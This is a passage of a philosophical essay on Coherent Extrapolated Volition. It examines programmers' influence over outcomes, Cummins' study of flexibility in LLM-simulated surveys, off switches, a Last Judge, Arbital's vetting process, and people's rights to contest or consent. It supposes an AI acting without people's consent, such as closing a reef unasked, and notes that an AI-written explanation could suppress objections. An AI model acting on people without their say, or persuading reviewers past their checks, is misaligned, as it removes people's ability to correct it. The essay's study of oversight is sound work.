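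He thinks the programmers should have about three tries, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future". A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of $n$ results takes $\log_2 n$ bits, and $\log_2 3$ is about 1.6. He would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen tries, or 4 bits. If a first attempt fails, he wants the programmers to rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

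Limiting how many methods the programmers can try quite effectively restricts their ability to choose one for its result. Suppose each method has an independent 10% chance of producing a result that they privately favour. Their chance of getting such a result at least once is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, with three tries and 81% with sixteen.

But the limit covers only choices made after seeing a result, not the years the programmers spend designing the first method. If a million starting methods were all defensible and the team could foresee where each would lead, choosing one would give it about 20 bits of control over the outcome. A team that had no idea where they would lead would have no such control, however many methods there were. The limit therefore protects outsiders best when the programmers can't predict what their method will do, which is also when they have most reason to worry about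 running it.

Yudkowsky allows a similar search when the volitions fail to cohere. The system may try only a few plausible definitions of what humanity "wants", and it must look only for agreement and accept the first adequate answer. In his example, it varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation. If these fail, it should give up. These rules prevent the programmers from searching for a result they like, but a search for agreement can still favour some people, because a method that smooths away unusual opinions will find agreement sooner than one that preserves them.

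### The same people under 252 settings

Simulated surveys already show how much the choice of $f$ can matter when the evidence stays the same. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) had language models answer two psychological scales as each of 85 people who had completed them. One scale measured belief that the world is just, and the other compared gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He used 252 combinations of four choices that a researcher has to make: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic information to include, and whether to ask the questions together or separately.

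Among the real people, the correlation between the two scales was 0.26. Among the simulated ones, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the settings. A researcher could therefore have reported that believers in a just world favour white Americans more, favour them less, or do neither. The most accurate combination of settings gave a correlation of 0.24. Raising the randomness setting in that combination from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00.

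With only 85 people, the real correlation is uncertain too. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations' typical error was 0.26, so as a group they did about as well as another small sample of people would have. But an analyst who picks one combination may get an error larger or smaller than that. Random noise in the models' answers doesn't alone explain the variation, because the combinations with randomness set to zero covered the same range.

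An analyst who ran every combination of settings and reported the one they liked best would have nearly 8 bits of influence by Yudkowsky's measure. They wouldn't need to cheat, since most of the settings are easy to defend.

In a further test, Cummins reanalysed a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues that had simulated American voters. The original simulation reproduced the relationships between the voters' answers quite well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the simulated and real patterns. Cummins tried 66 combinations on 500 of the voters. Among the 53 that produced usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

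Settings that worked everywhere were also hard to find. In the study of 85 people, combinations that were better at ranking people by their belief in a just world tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between the scales. One group of settings that did best on the voters had done rather badly on that correlation. The newer models in the comparison were not consistently better than the older ones, although all are now well behind the best available.

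Cummins recommends that researchers state their aim and their standard of success before they begin, show how the results vary across reasonable settings, and choose settings on one group of people before testing them on another. When he tried the last precaution on his own data, the best settings from one half of the voters worked almost as well on the other half. In the smaller group, however, settings that matched the first half to within 0.003 missed the second by 0.38.

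A CEV team could follow all this advice for the part of $f$ that predicts present behaviour, and with enough human data it might settle on a very accurate model. But the team couldn't use accuracy to choose between the sensible and anti-rational Freds, and it couldn't test predictions about $T$ because nobody has undergone it. The advice to state a method in advance and show how the results vary would still help with these choices, because outsiders could see whether the team had changed its method after an unwelcome result and whether a conclusion depended on one unusual setting.

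### Supplying answers and choosing the method

When AI developers ask the public how their systems should behave, the answers mostly add to what CEV would treat as evidence, $E$. Those answers may change the result a great deal, but the developers usually still write the questions, decide whom to ask, interpret the answers and choose what to do when people disagree. A participant who says that an AI should respect tradition has added to $E$, but to help choose the method they would need a say in whether $T$ should treat attachment to tradition as a value or as a bias.

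If the public is asked to choose the method, someone must first choose the rule for counting the votes, and that choice needs a method too. No starting point is neutral, but some are better than others. As Carlsmith notes, people who can't agree on the best voting rule may all reject one under which everybody loses horribly. Fred's people and the designers might likewise agree that neither group should decide alone which of Fred's habits are mistakes.

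Many of the choices are also too technical for most people to judge directly, but they can have consequences that a non-expert understands. Yudkowsky expects the choices to concern mathematical viewpoints and training procedures, with no mention of political parties or countries. Fred can't say how much randomness a model should have or how to measure a planner's complexity. But if someone explains that the AI will conclude he gives away his fish out of generosity under one setting and out of weakness under another, he can say which setting he objects to and why.

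## Who can contest the result

Fred can complain about the modelling method before the AI runs. But suppose he hears nothing until the AI has concluded that he gives away his fish because he can't say no to his neighbours, and that an idealised Fred would keep them. Fred protests that this is wrong. His protest might seem to add nothing, since the AI could have simulated him hearing the news.

But any simulation of Fred's reaction comes from the model that Fred is disputing. If the AI has mistaken his generosity for weakness, it will simulate a man who gives in to his neighbours and would be relieved to keep his fish. The real Fred's reaction comes from his actual mind, including anything about it that the AI missed.

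### What an objection is worth

Suppose the model is wrong about a person in 10% of cases. When it is wrong, the person objects to the result 70% of the time. When it is right, they still object 20% of the time, perhaps because they misunderstood it or haven't thought about the question for as long as their idealised self. A thousand results then divide like this:

| | Person objects | Person stays silent | Total |
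|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Model right | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 objections, 70 concern real errors, so an objection raises the chance that the model is wrong from 10% to 28%. If someone doesn't object, the chance falls to 4%, because only 30 of the 750 uncontested results are wrong. The model is still probably right about someone who objects, so an objection alone doesn't establish that the model is wrong. But a reviewer who checked only the contested results would look at a quarter of all results and come across 70% of the errors.

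More generally, if people object to a share $h$ of the wrong results and a share $r$ of the right ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.1h}{0.1h + 0.9r}$$

When someone is as likely to object to a wrong result as to a right one ($h = r$), an objection carries no information and the chance of error stays at 10%. A simulated objector comes close to this. Suppose that in nine out of ten wrong cases the simulation shares the model's mistake and objects 20% of the time, as it would to a correct result. In the tenth, it objects 70% of the time, as the living person would. Then $h = 0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 25\%$. An objection from the simulation raises the chance of error only to 12%, and its silence lowers it to 9%.

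The nine-tenths figure is invented, but a model and its simulated objector will usually share some mistakes. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were closer to a generic model than to the people they represented, and asking the twins whether they were accurate would not have revealed this.

A simulated person can still catch mistakes made outside the model of that person. If the AI models Fred correctly but accidentally leaves the islanders out when it adds up the volitions, the simulated Fred can notice this as well as the living Fred can. Another team could also build a second model from different evidence, which would be a better check than the first model's prediction about itself, but Fred is the obvious person to supply that evidence.

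The living Fred is only partly independent of the model. He believes his own story about why he wants to kill Steve, so if the AI relies on what he says, he and the model will make the same mistake and he won't object. The AI could also influence him if it writes the explanation he reads. A persuasive explanation would reduce objections without reducing errors, so someone outside the project should at least check it.

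Objections from several people can be much stronger evidence than an objection from one. If two islanders independently object to the same result, the chance that it is wrong rises from 28% to 58%, and with three it reaches 83%. If the second and third only repeat what the first told them, the chance stays at 28%.

Whether 28% justifies holding back depends on the stakes. On these figures, the AI should hold back after one objection if acting on a wrong result would be more than about 2.6 times as bad as withholding a right one ($0.72/0.28 \approx 2.6$). After silence, it should hold back only if acting on a wrong result would be more than about 24 times as bad. For an irreversible decision about humanity's future, the ratio may be higher than 24.

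### Fred's word against his volition

Yudkowsky treats disagreement differently depending on who is doing the extrapolating. Between humans, he thinks Fred's objection is decisive if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. He allows for exceptions, such as parents and children. He also doesn't think respecting Fred means giving him whatever he demands. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous but grants it when he angrily orders it to obey.

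In Question 6 of the essay's closing list, Philip Sutton asks what happens if someone disagrees with CEV. Yudkowsky directs part of his reply at people who speculate about what a CEV would decide. He then asks Sutton to "imagine the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition." He thinks arguing with it would also be harmful, because people would be inventing arguments against a conclusion they would otherwise have reached themselves.

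Yet he doesn't want anyone to defer to a CEV. He writes that it has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to move his opinions towards it. He thinks people need to keep making their own decisions so that one day they can "grow up and vote". He also thinks a CEV that argued with humanity or displayed its reasoning would hurt us, because we would start asking it for answers instead of working out our own philosophies. Fred can therefore keep disagreeing, but his disagreement doesn't oblige the AI to do anything.

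There are good reasons to treat the two situations differently. A well-built AI might extrapolate people more reliably than their friends do and be less likely to meddle. A friend deciding whether to overrule Fred is also usually dealing with Fred's own life, while a CEV deals with everyone's, so giving Fred the final word there would let him decide for eight billion people.

But the argument from the AI's greater skill depends on its extrapolation being accurate, which Fred may be disputing. Let $V$ be his true extrapolated volition and $\hat{V}$ the AI's estimate of it. Although arguing with $V$ may well be silly, Fred can only encounter $\hat{V}$, and if the two differ, he may be defending his real volition against a mistaken account of it.

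Yudkowsky lists several reasons why he might disagree with a CEV: he may have missed something, he may be an "ornery guy" who would find fault with anything, his own extrapolated volition may differ from humanity's, the extrapolation may be wrong, or a different initial dynamic might have given another answer. The fault is his only in the first two cases. In the third, his idealised self would object too, but other people's volitions have outweighed his. Neither Fred nor the AI can tell which case applies just by consulting the model.

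How much we can learn from the living person's reaction also depends on the distance of the extrapolation. Someone can test a short-distance extrapolation by explaining it to the person, who should readily agree. If Fred looks inside both boxes and still asks for the empty one, an AI that predicted he would want the other has misjudged Fred or the distance.

At medium distance, the AI predicts that Fred will protest at first, so the protest alone gives it little new information, but his reasons may give it more. If the AI predicts that Fred will defend killing Steve by talking about public safety, and he instead produces evidence that Steve is about to attack a child, the AI should reconsider.

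At long distance, almost any future might upset Fred. Suppose he objects to 75% of the wrong results and 60% of the right ones. His objection then raises the chance of error from 10% to just 12%, the same as the simulated Fred's objection did.

The present Fred and the idealised Fred may also disagree when the AI has made no mistake, as they do about killing Steve. The disagreement is harder to resolve when the idealised Fred wants something that the living Fred refuses. Suppose the AI concludes that after fifty years of reflection Fred would want his mind copied into a computer, but the living Fred says no. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules already give distant selves more power to prevent things than to request them. It would be natural to also let the living Fred refuse anything done to him, so that the AI acts only if neither version of him objects.

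This would sometimes let Fred harm himself, for instance by refusing a vaccine that he wrongly believes is poisonous. People already accept that risk when they let a competent adult refuse treatment. They accept it less readily when the refusal endangers others, and most of CEV's results would affect others. It is therefore better to treat an objection to those results as a reason to check them than as a veto.

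Yudkowsky gives a person's immediate decision some weight in their extrapolated volition, although it may be overridden if their future self would "predictably shriek in horror". He expects CEV to turn gradually into direct voting as people become wise enough that their decisions match their volitions. Living people would eventually have the final say, but the AI would decide when they are ready.

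### The checks the proposals contain

In Yudkowsky's description of CEV, the AI replaces itself with something else or shuts down if our extrapolated selves wouldn't want it to act on extrapolated volitions. It also looks for future regrets. Yudkowsky writes, "If we scream, the rules change", and if we would predictably scream later, the rules change now. Everyone in the extrapolation base has this check, but only through their models. If the AI wrongly models Fred as welcoming the result, it won't predict his scream. The quoted line suggests that actual screams should count too, but the essay doesn't describe a way for the AI to receive them.

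The programmers have a more ordinary check, an off switch. Yudkowsky's rule is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", and he lets them vote on using the switch or hand the decision to somebody else. He expects a last decision, after which the AI runs irrevocably and the programmers have no special role. Until then, he argues, anyone can say no and humanity will be "no worse off than before". That is true only if delay is harmless, but he also expects less careful teams to build something lethal, in which case switching off a good CEV could be a terrible mistake.

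To use the switch sensibly, the programmers need to know what the AI is about to do, but letting them peek at the predicted result is controversial. In an example from Arbital's article, ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at the predicted result, and see a future without glorious deaths in battle. They are horrified and tempted to override it. If they refuse to look, they avoid the temptation, but a programming mistake turns their world into paperclips. Looking lets them find such mistakes, but it also lets them replace humanity's volition with their own. The article adds that the simulated future might contain things that damage the viewer's mind.

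The Last Judge is a compromise between these risks. This person, whom the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness, sees the predicted outcome but can only let the AI proceed or stop it. Yudkowsky isn't sure that CEV needs a Last Judge and warns that it would be hard to set one up safely. But he reassures Christian Rovner, the reader who worried about majorities coercing individuals, that the Last Judge "has to say 'Yes' first".

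The judge's task could be dreadful. In Yudkowsky's example, the outcome includes the super-infants he worried about. The judge would see their weeping parents, read wise philosophical arguments for what had happened to the children, and then decide whether to stop the AI. Yudkowsky thinks that if he wrote down ten questions like this, he would answer some wrong.

The Last Judge is a living person and so is partly independent of the models, but the judge can't catch some mistakes. The judge sees the outcome the AI predicts, so if the prediction is wrong, the judge may approve a future that never happens. A judge reviewing the future of eight billion people is also unlikely to notice what the AI got wrong about fishing on Fred's islands.

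Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing beyond the refusal itself. This would limit the programmers' influence, but it would also give the judge a strong personal reason to say "proceed". After a refusal, the programmers would have to make their next attempt without knowing what was wrong with the result.

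Arbital warns that if a project had to try a dozen definitions of CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden. If the judge stops 70% of bad results and 20% of good ones, as in the earlier example, and one attempt in ten is bad, only 4% of those that pass are bad. If nine in ten are bad, 77% of those that pass are bad, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

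The most elaborate check is Arbital's three-stage process. It addresses the fear that 90% of people might turn out to be "selfish bastards" even after a proper extrapolation, and might vote for a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The AI would proceed as follows:

1. It extrapolates everyone and works out what they coherently want*. If any extrapolated person worries about the later check, the AI deletes that worry, so that the check can't influence the result in advance.
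2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and asks whether this group would approve or reject everyone's result. The group can't amend it. The AI also removes any thought of holding out for a better alternative, because the question is whether the result is too horrible to allow.
3. If the contributors reject the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again without the parts of people that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolation then votes on this fallback. If it rejects the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely.

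The process can end in three ways, so it allows at most as much influence as Yudkowsky's three tries gave the programmers. But the AI would take the votes from extrapolations of the contributors, not from the living people, so a contributor who disliked the result couldn't use the process to stop it.

This is a sensible precaution against bad values, which an accurate extrapolation would expose. It is less useful against modelling errors, because the AI models the contributors with the same methods as everyone else. If those methods misclassify Fred's loyalty as weakness, they may misclassify the contributors' loyalty too, and the contributors will then see nothing wrong with the result.

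The article considers a hypothetical objector, Alice, who hasn't contributed to the project and demands that the AI include the part of her that would act against everyone else if it had the power. The designers can reply that she has no grounds for complaint, since she would do the same to them. That is a good reply if the AI has judged her correctly. If it has wrongly concluded that she would be ruthless, she loses some of her influence because of something she would never do, and the process gives her no way to contest that conclusion.

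| Check | Who holds it | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in escape hatch | Everyone's extrapolated volitions | The future the AI predicts | Replace the dynamic or end it |
| Off switch before launch | The programmers | Their tests, and the result if they peek | Stop the project or start again |
| Last Judge | One living person | The predicted outcome | Proceed or stop |
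| Contributors' vote | The contributors' extrapolated volitions | Everyone's result, then the fallback | Approve or reject each |

An ordinary living person in the base has none of these checks. Yudkowsky's reply to Rovner helps explain why. Rovner wanted some rights to hold regardless of what the majority thought. Yudkowsky answered that if he wrote ten such rights into the initial dynamic, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He guessed that humanity's chosen successor to CEV would contain a bill of rights, but he wouldn't write one himself.

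This argument counts more against fixing what people may do than against letting them object. A rule that forbids slavery decides one question for everybody in advance, while a rule that someone must investigate Fred's complaint leaves the answer open and may help the AI find it.

### What it takes to contest a decision

Political theory has a developed account of a power that CEV leaves out, the power to contest decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that democracy needs a contestatory side as well as an electoral one. Few of us would call a country democratic, however fair its elections, if it had no viable opposition or independent judiciary to challenge the government.

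In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) uses the Roman republic as an example. Romans elected officials and could also control them in other ways. Citizens ran the courts without direct control by officials, could appeal against abuse to popular assemblies or the tribunes, and could gather in the forum to protest, often riotously. Every office also had several holders, so citizens could get one official to act against another. Pettit calls this arrangement polycentric because power and the means of controlling it were spread over many centres.

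Giving everyone equal weight in CEV resembles the electoral side of democracy, though nobody actually votes. To have something like democracy's other side, the ability to contest decisions, Fred would need notice of the result, the reasons for it, standing to challenge it, and a remedy if his challenge succeeded.

Notice means telling a person what the AI has concluded while the AI can still change course. This is easy to arrange for a programmer but difficult for a hunter-gatherer.

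Fred would also need reasons, since he can't identify a mistake in a conclusion without knowing what it's based on. Giving him reasons conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's wish for a CEV that will "shut up and help". Yudkowsky does want any lasting arrangement to work through rules people can understand, but Fred could understand a rule without knowing why the AI thinks he would choose it. The project could meet part of Yudkowsky's concern by giving Fred only the evidence about himself and the main conclusions drawn from it, while a smaller group of reviewers sees the rest. Fred could then dispute what he was shown without having an oracle to consult about how to live.

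Standing means that someone has to consider Fred's objection even though he isn't a contributor and few people agree with him. The Last Judge can stop the AI on Fred's behalf but has no duty to listen to him.

A remedy requires someone with the authority to pause the AI, correct the evidence and run the extrapolation again. Suppose Fred shows that much of the AI's information about him came from his brother, who misreported his views. Removing the brother's reports may change the result, but Fred doesn't get to choose the new one. Reviewers would also need rules against repeating the extrapolation until they liked the result.

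People who can judge complicated evidence carefully may not be typical of everyone affected. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, observes that deliberative democracy combines a deliberative ideal with a democratic one, and the two often conflict. The Last Judge is an extreme case of careful deliberation by very few people. An open vote on the predicted outcome would include everyone but give most of them little chance to study it. An objection procedure can let anyone raise a problem and have a smaller group investigate it.

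### A right that already exists

European law gives people the right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

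Suppose a bank's software rejects a customer's loan application because it wrongly matches her to a debtor with the same name. She can request a human review, explain that the debt isn't hers, and have the bank correct the decision. Using the software to predict her reaction wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would simulate a customer who owes the debt.

The European Commission proposed loosening the rule in Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, member states were discussing a compromise draft that appeared to drop these changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

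The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the GDPR changes in that position and lists none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing right therefore remains in force, but the negotiations could still change it.

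Even in its present form, Article 22(3) would be hard to apply to CEV. The bank's reviewer can compare the file with the customer's documents, but no document shows what Fred would want after fifty years of growth. A reviewer could check whether Fred said what the AI attributes to him, and whether he rejects a conclusion that he should readily accept. The customer's case also mainly affects her and the bank, whereas a correction to Fred's model might change the result for everyone else and give them a reason to contest the correction.

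The bank can also reverse its decision next week. A CEV that runs irrevocably can't, so people would have to object before launch or the AI would have to begin with measures it could undo. Yudkowsky advises humanity to "take it sloooow" after such an AI arrives, which would leave more time for complaints.

### What a right to object would cost

If objecting brings better terms, people will object to results they would otherwise accept. Suppose half the people who would have stayed silent now object for this reason, so that people object to 85% of the wrong results and 60% of the right ones. A contested result then has only a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for results overall, and reviewers have to examine 625 results out of every thousand instead of 250.

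Yudkowsky is wary of this kind of manipulation. He would like the extrapolation to take his own choices into account, but not so transparently that he would be tempted to use his extrapolated vote for childish ends. Arbital's process removes strategic behavior from the models, but nobody can remove it from the living Fred, so the rules must not reward it. An objection to the evidence, such as Fred's complaint about his brother, can be checked, so it is much harder to fake than a dislike of the result.

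European legislators face a similar problem with people's requests to see the data that organisations hold about them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under the Council's position, an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it could demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as when someone sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. Requiring the organisation to prove the abuse seems fair, but a hundred islanders with the same real grievance might also send nearly identical objections, and a project that wanted to ignore them could call the objections a campaign.

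Giving each objector a veto would make the problem much worse. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of vetoing a good result, it survives only 11% of the time. If everyone alive had a veto, the AI would practically never act. Limiting the veto to selected people would avoid this, but governments, investors and senior researchers are in the best position to get themselves selected. They could then block anything that reduced their power.

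Investigating objections on their merits reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a government can hire experts to write a convincing complaint and Fred can't. The Roman tribunes suggest a partial answer, which is to appoint advocates to find and present the objections of people with little influence. Babies and people with advanced dementia would depend entirely on these advocates, who would have to guess what they wanted. Relatives who make such guesses for patients are often wrong.

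Letting objections block the outcome can also give the past control over the future. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might rejoice at the end of slavery, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He considers it guaranteed that something about humanity's distant future will horrify us, however good that future is. If he is right, people who could stop whatever horrified them would also stop moral progress.

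This is a strong reason to limit the effect of an objection. Fred's claim that the AI has misread him deserves investigation, but his disgust at how his great-grandchildren will live should count for little. In practice the two kinds of objection are hard to separate, because someone from 1800 could sincerely describe disgust at interracial marriage as evidence that the AI had misread human nature. Keeping living people out of the process doesn't solve the problem either. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity's first extrapolated volition might impose a bill of rights on every later system, even if people changed their minds.

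The 1800 example also depends on who reviews the result. A Last Judge drawn from the American voters of that year would almost certainly have been a white man, and might well have stopped a future without slavery. Nearly 900,000 enslaved people would also have had a say in a procedure open to everyone alive.

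## What participation would add if the model were perfect

An objection helps when the AI has misread someone. But suppose the AI has complete evidence about every living person, everyone agrees on how it should model and idealise them, and it correctly predicts what they would want. Suppose also that nearly everyone, including Fred, would want* the islanders to stop fishing on a reef near his home. The AI closes the reef without asking anybody, and Fred finds out when he can't paddle his canoe any further.

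Asking Fred first would not have improved the evidence, the method or the prediction. He may still think that someone should have asked.

### Consent that nobody gave

The designers could tell Fred that he would have consented if he had thought about the reef for long enough. Ronald Dworkin criticised this kind of argument in *The Original Position*, his 1973 essay on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had argued for principles for society on the grounds that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents or tastes. Dworkin objected that nobody had actually made this agreement and that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

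Dworkin imagines two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in. The other refuses because he is about to win, and the first tells him that he would have agreed before the game to a rule for throwing in such hands. In Dworkin's view, this shows at most that the rule is fair and sensible. If so, its fairness is the reason to follow it, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court shouldn't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

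The painting is a better example against Rawls than against CEV, because Rawls's imaginary people know less than real ones, while the extrapolated Fred knows more. An AI that extrapolated the owner on Monday would include the painting's value in what the modelled owner knows, and the modelled owner would refuse the $100. But the poker example does apply to CEV, because if the fish will otherwise run out, there is a reason to close the reef whether or not a wiser Fred would agree.

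Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters in its own right. Suppose a doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would have agreed to it. Enoch argues that the patient's wish to live isn't the whole justification, because she might have agreed for many other reasons, such as fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed. Likewise, the AI could have reason to care that Fred would want* the reef closed, whatever his grounds.

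Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is afraid of needles and may wish he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist who refuses because of a religious commitment at the centre of her life. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the first patient. He is unsure about the second, but thinks treating her is at least more troubling because it goes against who she takes herself to be. He calls the value at stake *nonalienation*.

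CEV seems almost designed to protect this value. Fred's hatred of Steve is like the fear of needles. He would rather not have it, and the idealising step removes it. The Christian Scientist is a harder case for CEV. Enoch assumes that she would give up her religion if she were rational, but he still thinks that her present commitment deserves respect. An AI that added knowledge to its model of her until she lost her faith would predict that she wants* the transfusion. Even if that prediction were perfectly accurate, a doctor who relied on it would be overriding the commitment she lives by now.

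Enoch's defence therefore supports CEV best when the extrapolation covers a short distance. Dworkin's own exception has a similar limit. He accepts that a doctor may consider what an unconscious, bleeding man would say, because the man is already inclined to want treatment and loses nothing by not being asked. Fred is awake, and it may be another twenty years before he is inclined to close the reef.

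### The last say

Enoch thinks consent protects a second value besides nonalienation, which he calls *sovereignty*. He imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter refusing to pass it because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, and on reflection he might agree with her. But it is his dinner, so if he insists, the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can't satisfy sovereignty, because what he would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant once he has actually decided.

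Enoch thinks sovereignty is central to politics. A dictator might govern in a way that fits everyone's deepest commitments, which would count in the dictator's favour, but the people would still have no say. He concludes that hypothetical consent can't make political authority legitimate. A perfect CEV would face the same objection, since it could give Fred a world that suits him without giving him any say in it.

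A defender of CEV can reply that the reef, unlike the salt, was never one person's to decide about. This answers Fred if he claims a personal right to decide, but it doesn't answer the islanders as a group, or humanity as a whole, who would have had the last say if the AI had held a vote.

Yudkowsky denies that CEV would take control away from humanity in this sense. When a reader, Samantha Atkins, told him that the AI would be a solution from outside humanity, he replied that the programmers and donors are human and intend the AI to fix things, so humanity would be solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". But he conceded that responsibility for a CEV's particular choices would be hard to trace until people could vote directly, because perhaps no human had ever intended them. Neither the designers nor Fred chose to close the reef, though the designers did choose to build the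 AI that closed it.

An emergency can excuse acting without consent. Enoch describes a man about to step onto a dangerous bridge. You can't warn him because you don't share a language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, so you hold him back. The excuse ends when the interpreter comes, because the man can then hear about the danger and decide for himself. An AI could use the same excuse for stopping someone from building a paperclip machine, but it would have a weaker one for closing the reef if the fish would last another ten years. Sovereignty matters less for babies and people with advanced dementia because they can't make the decision, but members of an uncontacted tribe can, even if contacting them would do harm.

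Actual consent has faults too. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts by observing that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. Someone who has only ever known hunger may agree to very poor terms. If frightened or badly informed people voted to switch on a CEV, they would have exercised their sovereignty, but they might have agreed to something that conflicts with what they care about most.

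### Arguing with the neighbours

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as participants in a discussion where anyone may speak and challenge any claim without coercion. He also insisted that people actually hold such discussions, because a philosopher can't settle the matter for them by reasoning alone. Taking part protects people from having their interests distorted by others, and lets them criticise how others describe their own needs. By reaching agreement, they also form a common will.

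Under the assumptions of the reef case, nobody distorts Fred's interests. CEV would also model the criticism, since the people it extrapolates have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wants this partly for realism and partly because some social influences make people nicer. He thinks social interaction is probably intractable to predict, though no more so than an individual's volition. If the AI could predict it anyway, its simulated debate could meet Habermas's conditions better than any real one, because all eight billion people could speak without running out of time or fearing their employers.

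The simulation would not, however, create an agreement between the living islanders. Suppose the simulated Fred and his simulated neighbours agree to leave the reef alone for ten years. If the living Fred fishes there at night, he may harm the reef, but he hasn't broken a promise, because he never made one.

The living islanders also won't have heard the arguments. If a storm destroys their other fishing grounds, they won't know whether the reasons for the closure still apply. The AI could decide that for them too, or publish the simulated debate. Fred would then have the reasons, but he and his neighbours wouldn't have agreed to anything until they accepted them.

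### Choices nobody has made yet

What Fred would want for the reef has a correct answer, but other questions may not have one yet. Yudkowsky says that spread can come from quantum randomness, facts the AI doesn't know, or calculations too hard to complete. Complete evidence would remove only the spread caused by missing facts. A correct prediction might still be that Fred is equally likely to become a healer or a navigator, depending on a decision he hasn't made.

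The AI could toss a coin and arrange for Fred to become a navigator. He would have had the same chance of becoming one if he had chosen for himself, and the AI can't have got his choice wrong, because he never made one. But after the coin toss, he still wouldn't know what he wants to be. If he decided for himself to be a healer, he might come to care about healing and judge later choices by it.

This is the strongest case for the living person's decision because it doesn't depend on valuing consent or sovereignty. Even someone who cares only about matching the world to people's volitions has to admit that Fred has no volition to match here until he makes up his mind. A better model would only describe the odds more precisely.

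Yudkowsky accepts this and wants CEV to "leave options open, waiting for our decision" when humanity's course isn't predictable. He thinks a grand unifying theory of morality is unlikely, so people will have to answer some questions by deciding them.

Arbital discusses a related problem in which a person prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings fits all these preferences. A helper could explain the circle and ask what the person wants done about it, but the answer might vary wildly depending on how the helper explained it. Alternatively, the helper could let the person pick the topping and concentrate on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

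The argument applies less often to groups. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of coming to favour proposal X. If people decide independently, about 60% of the world's eight billion people will favour it, and the AI can be practically certain that X will win a majority before anyone has decided.

If people influence one another, their uncertainty may not average out. Suppose that one great debate will shape everybody's opinion. There is a 75% chance that it leaves 70% of people in favour of X, and a 25% chance that it leaves only 30% in favour. Each person's chance of favouring X is the same as before:

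$$0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

But X now has a one in four chance of losing. The AI could simulate the debate a million times and learn these odds very accurately. It would have no reason to treat the result of any one simulation as humanity's answer. A real debate would produce that answer, so Habermas's demand for actual discussion is strongest on questions like this.

Leaving a choice open isn't always possible or right. If the fish are about to run out, letting the islanders keep fishing the reef while they deliberate would close off one of their options. The AI could instead close the reef for a year and ask them to decide within that time. Some delays cause irreversible harm, as when patients die while the public debates a treatment, and then the AI has to act on the best information it has. And if Fred hasn't decided whether to forgive Steve or kill him, the AI shouldn't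 keep both options open, because Fred's uncertainty doesn't entitle him to a choice that belongs to someone else.

The eventual move to direct voting gives people sovereignty, but it doesn't change the outcome on settled questions, because people who are wise enough to vote directly will vote as the AI predicted. On unsettled questions, their votes can change the outcome.

This also suggests that people don't need to become wise before voting on the unsettled questions. The AI could first rule out any option their extrapolated selves would reject. None of the remaining options would be a mistake by CEV's standard, so even the present Fred could safely choose among them.

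### Taking part for its own sake

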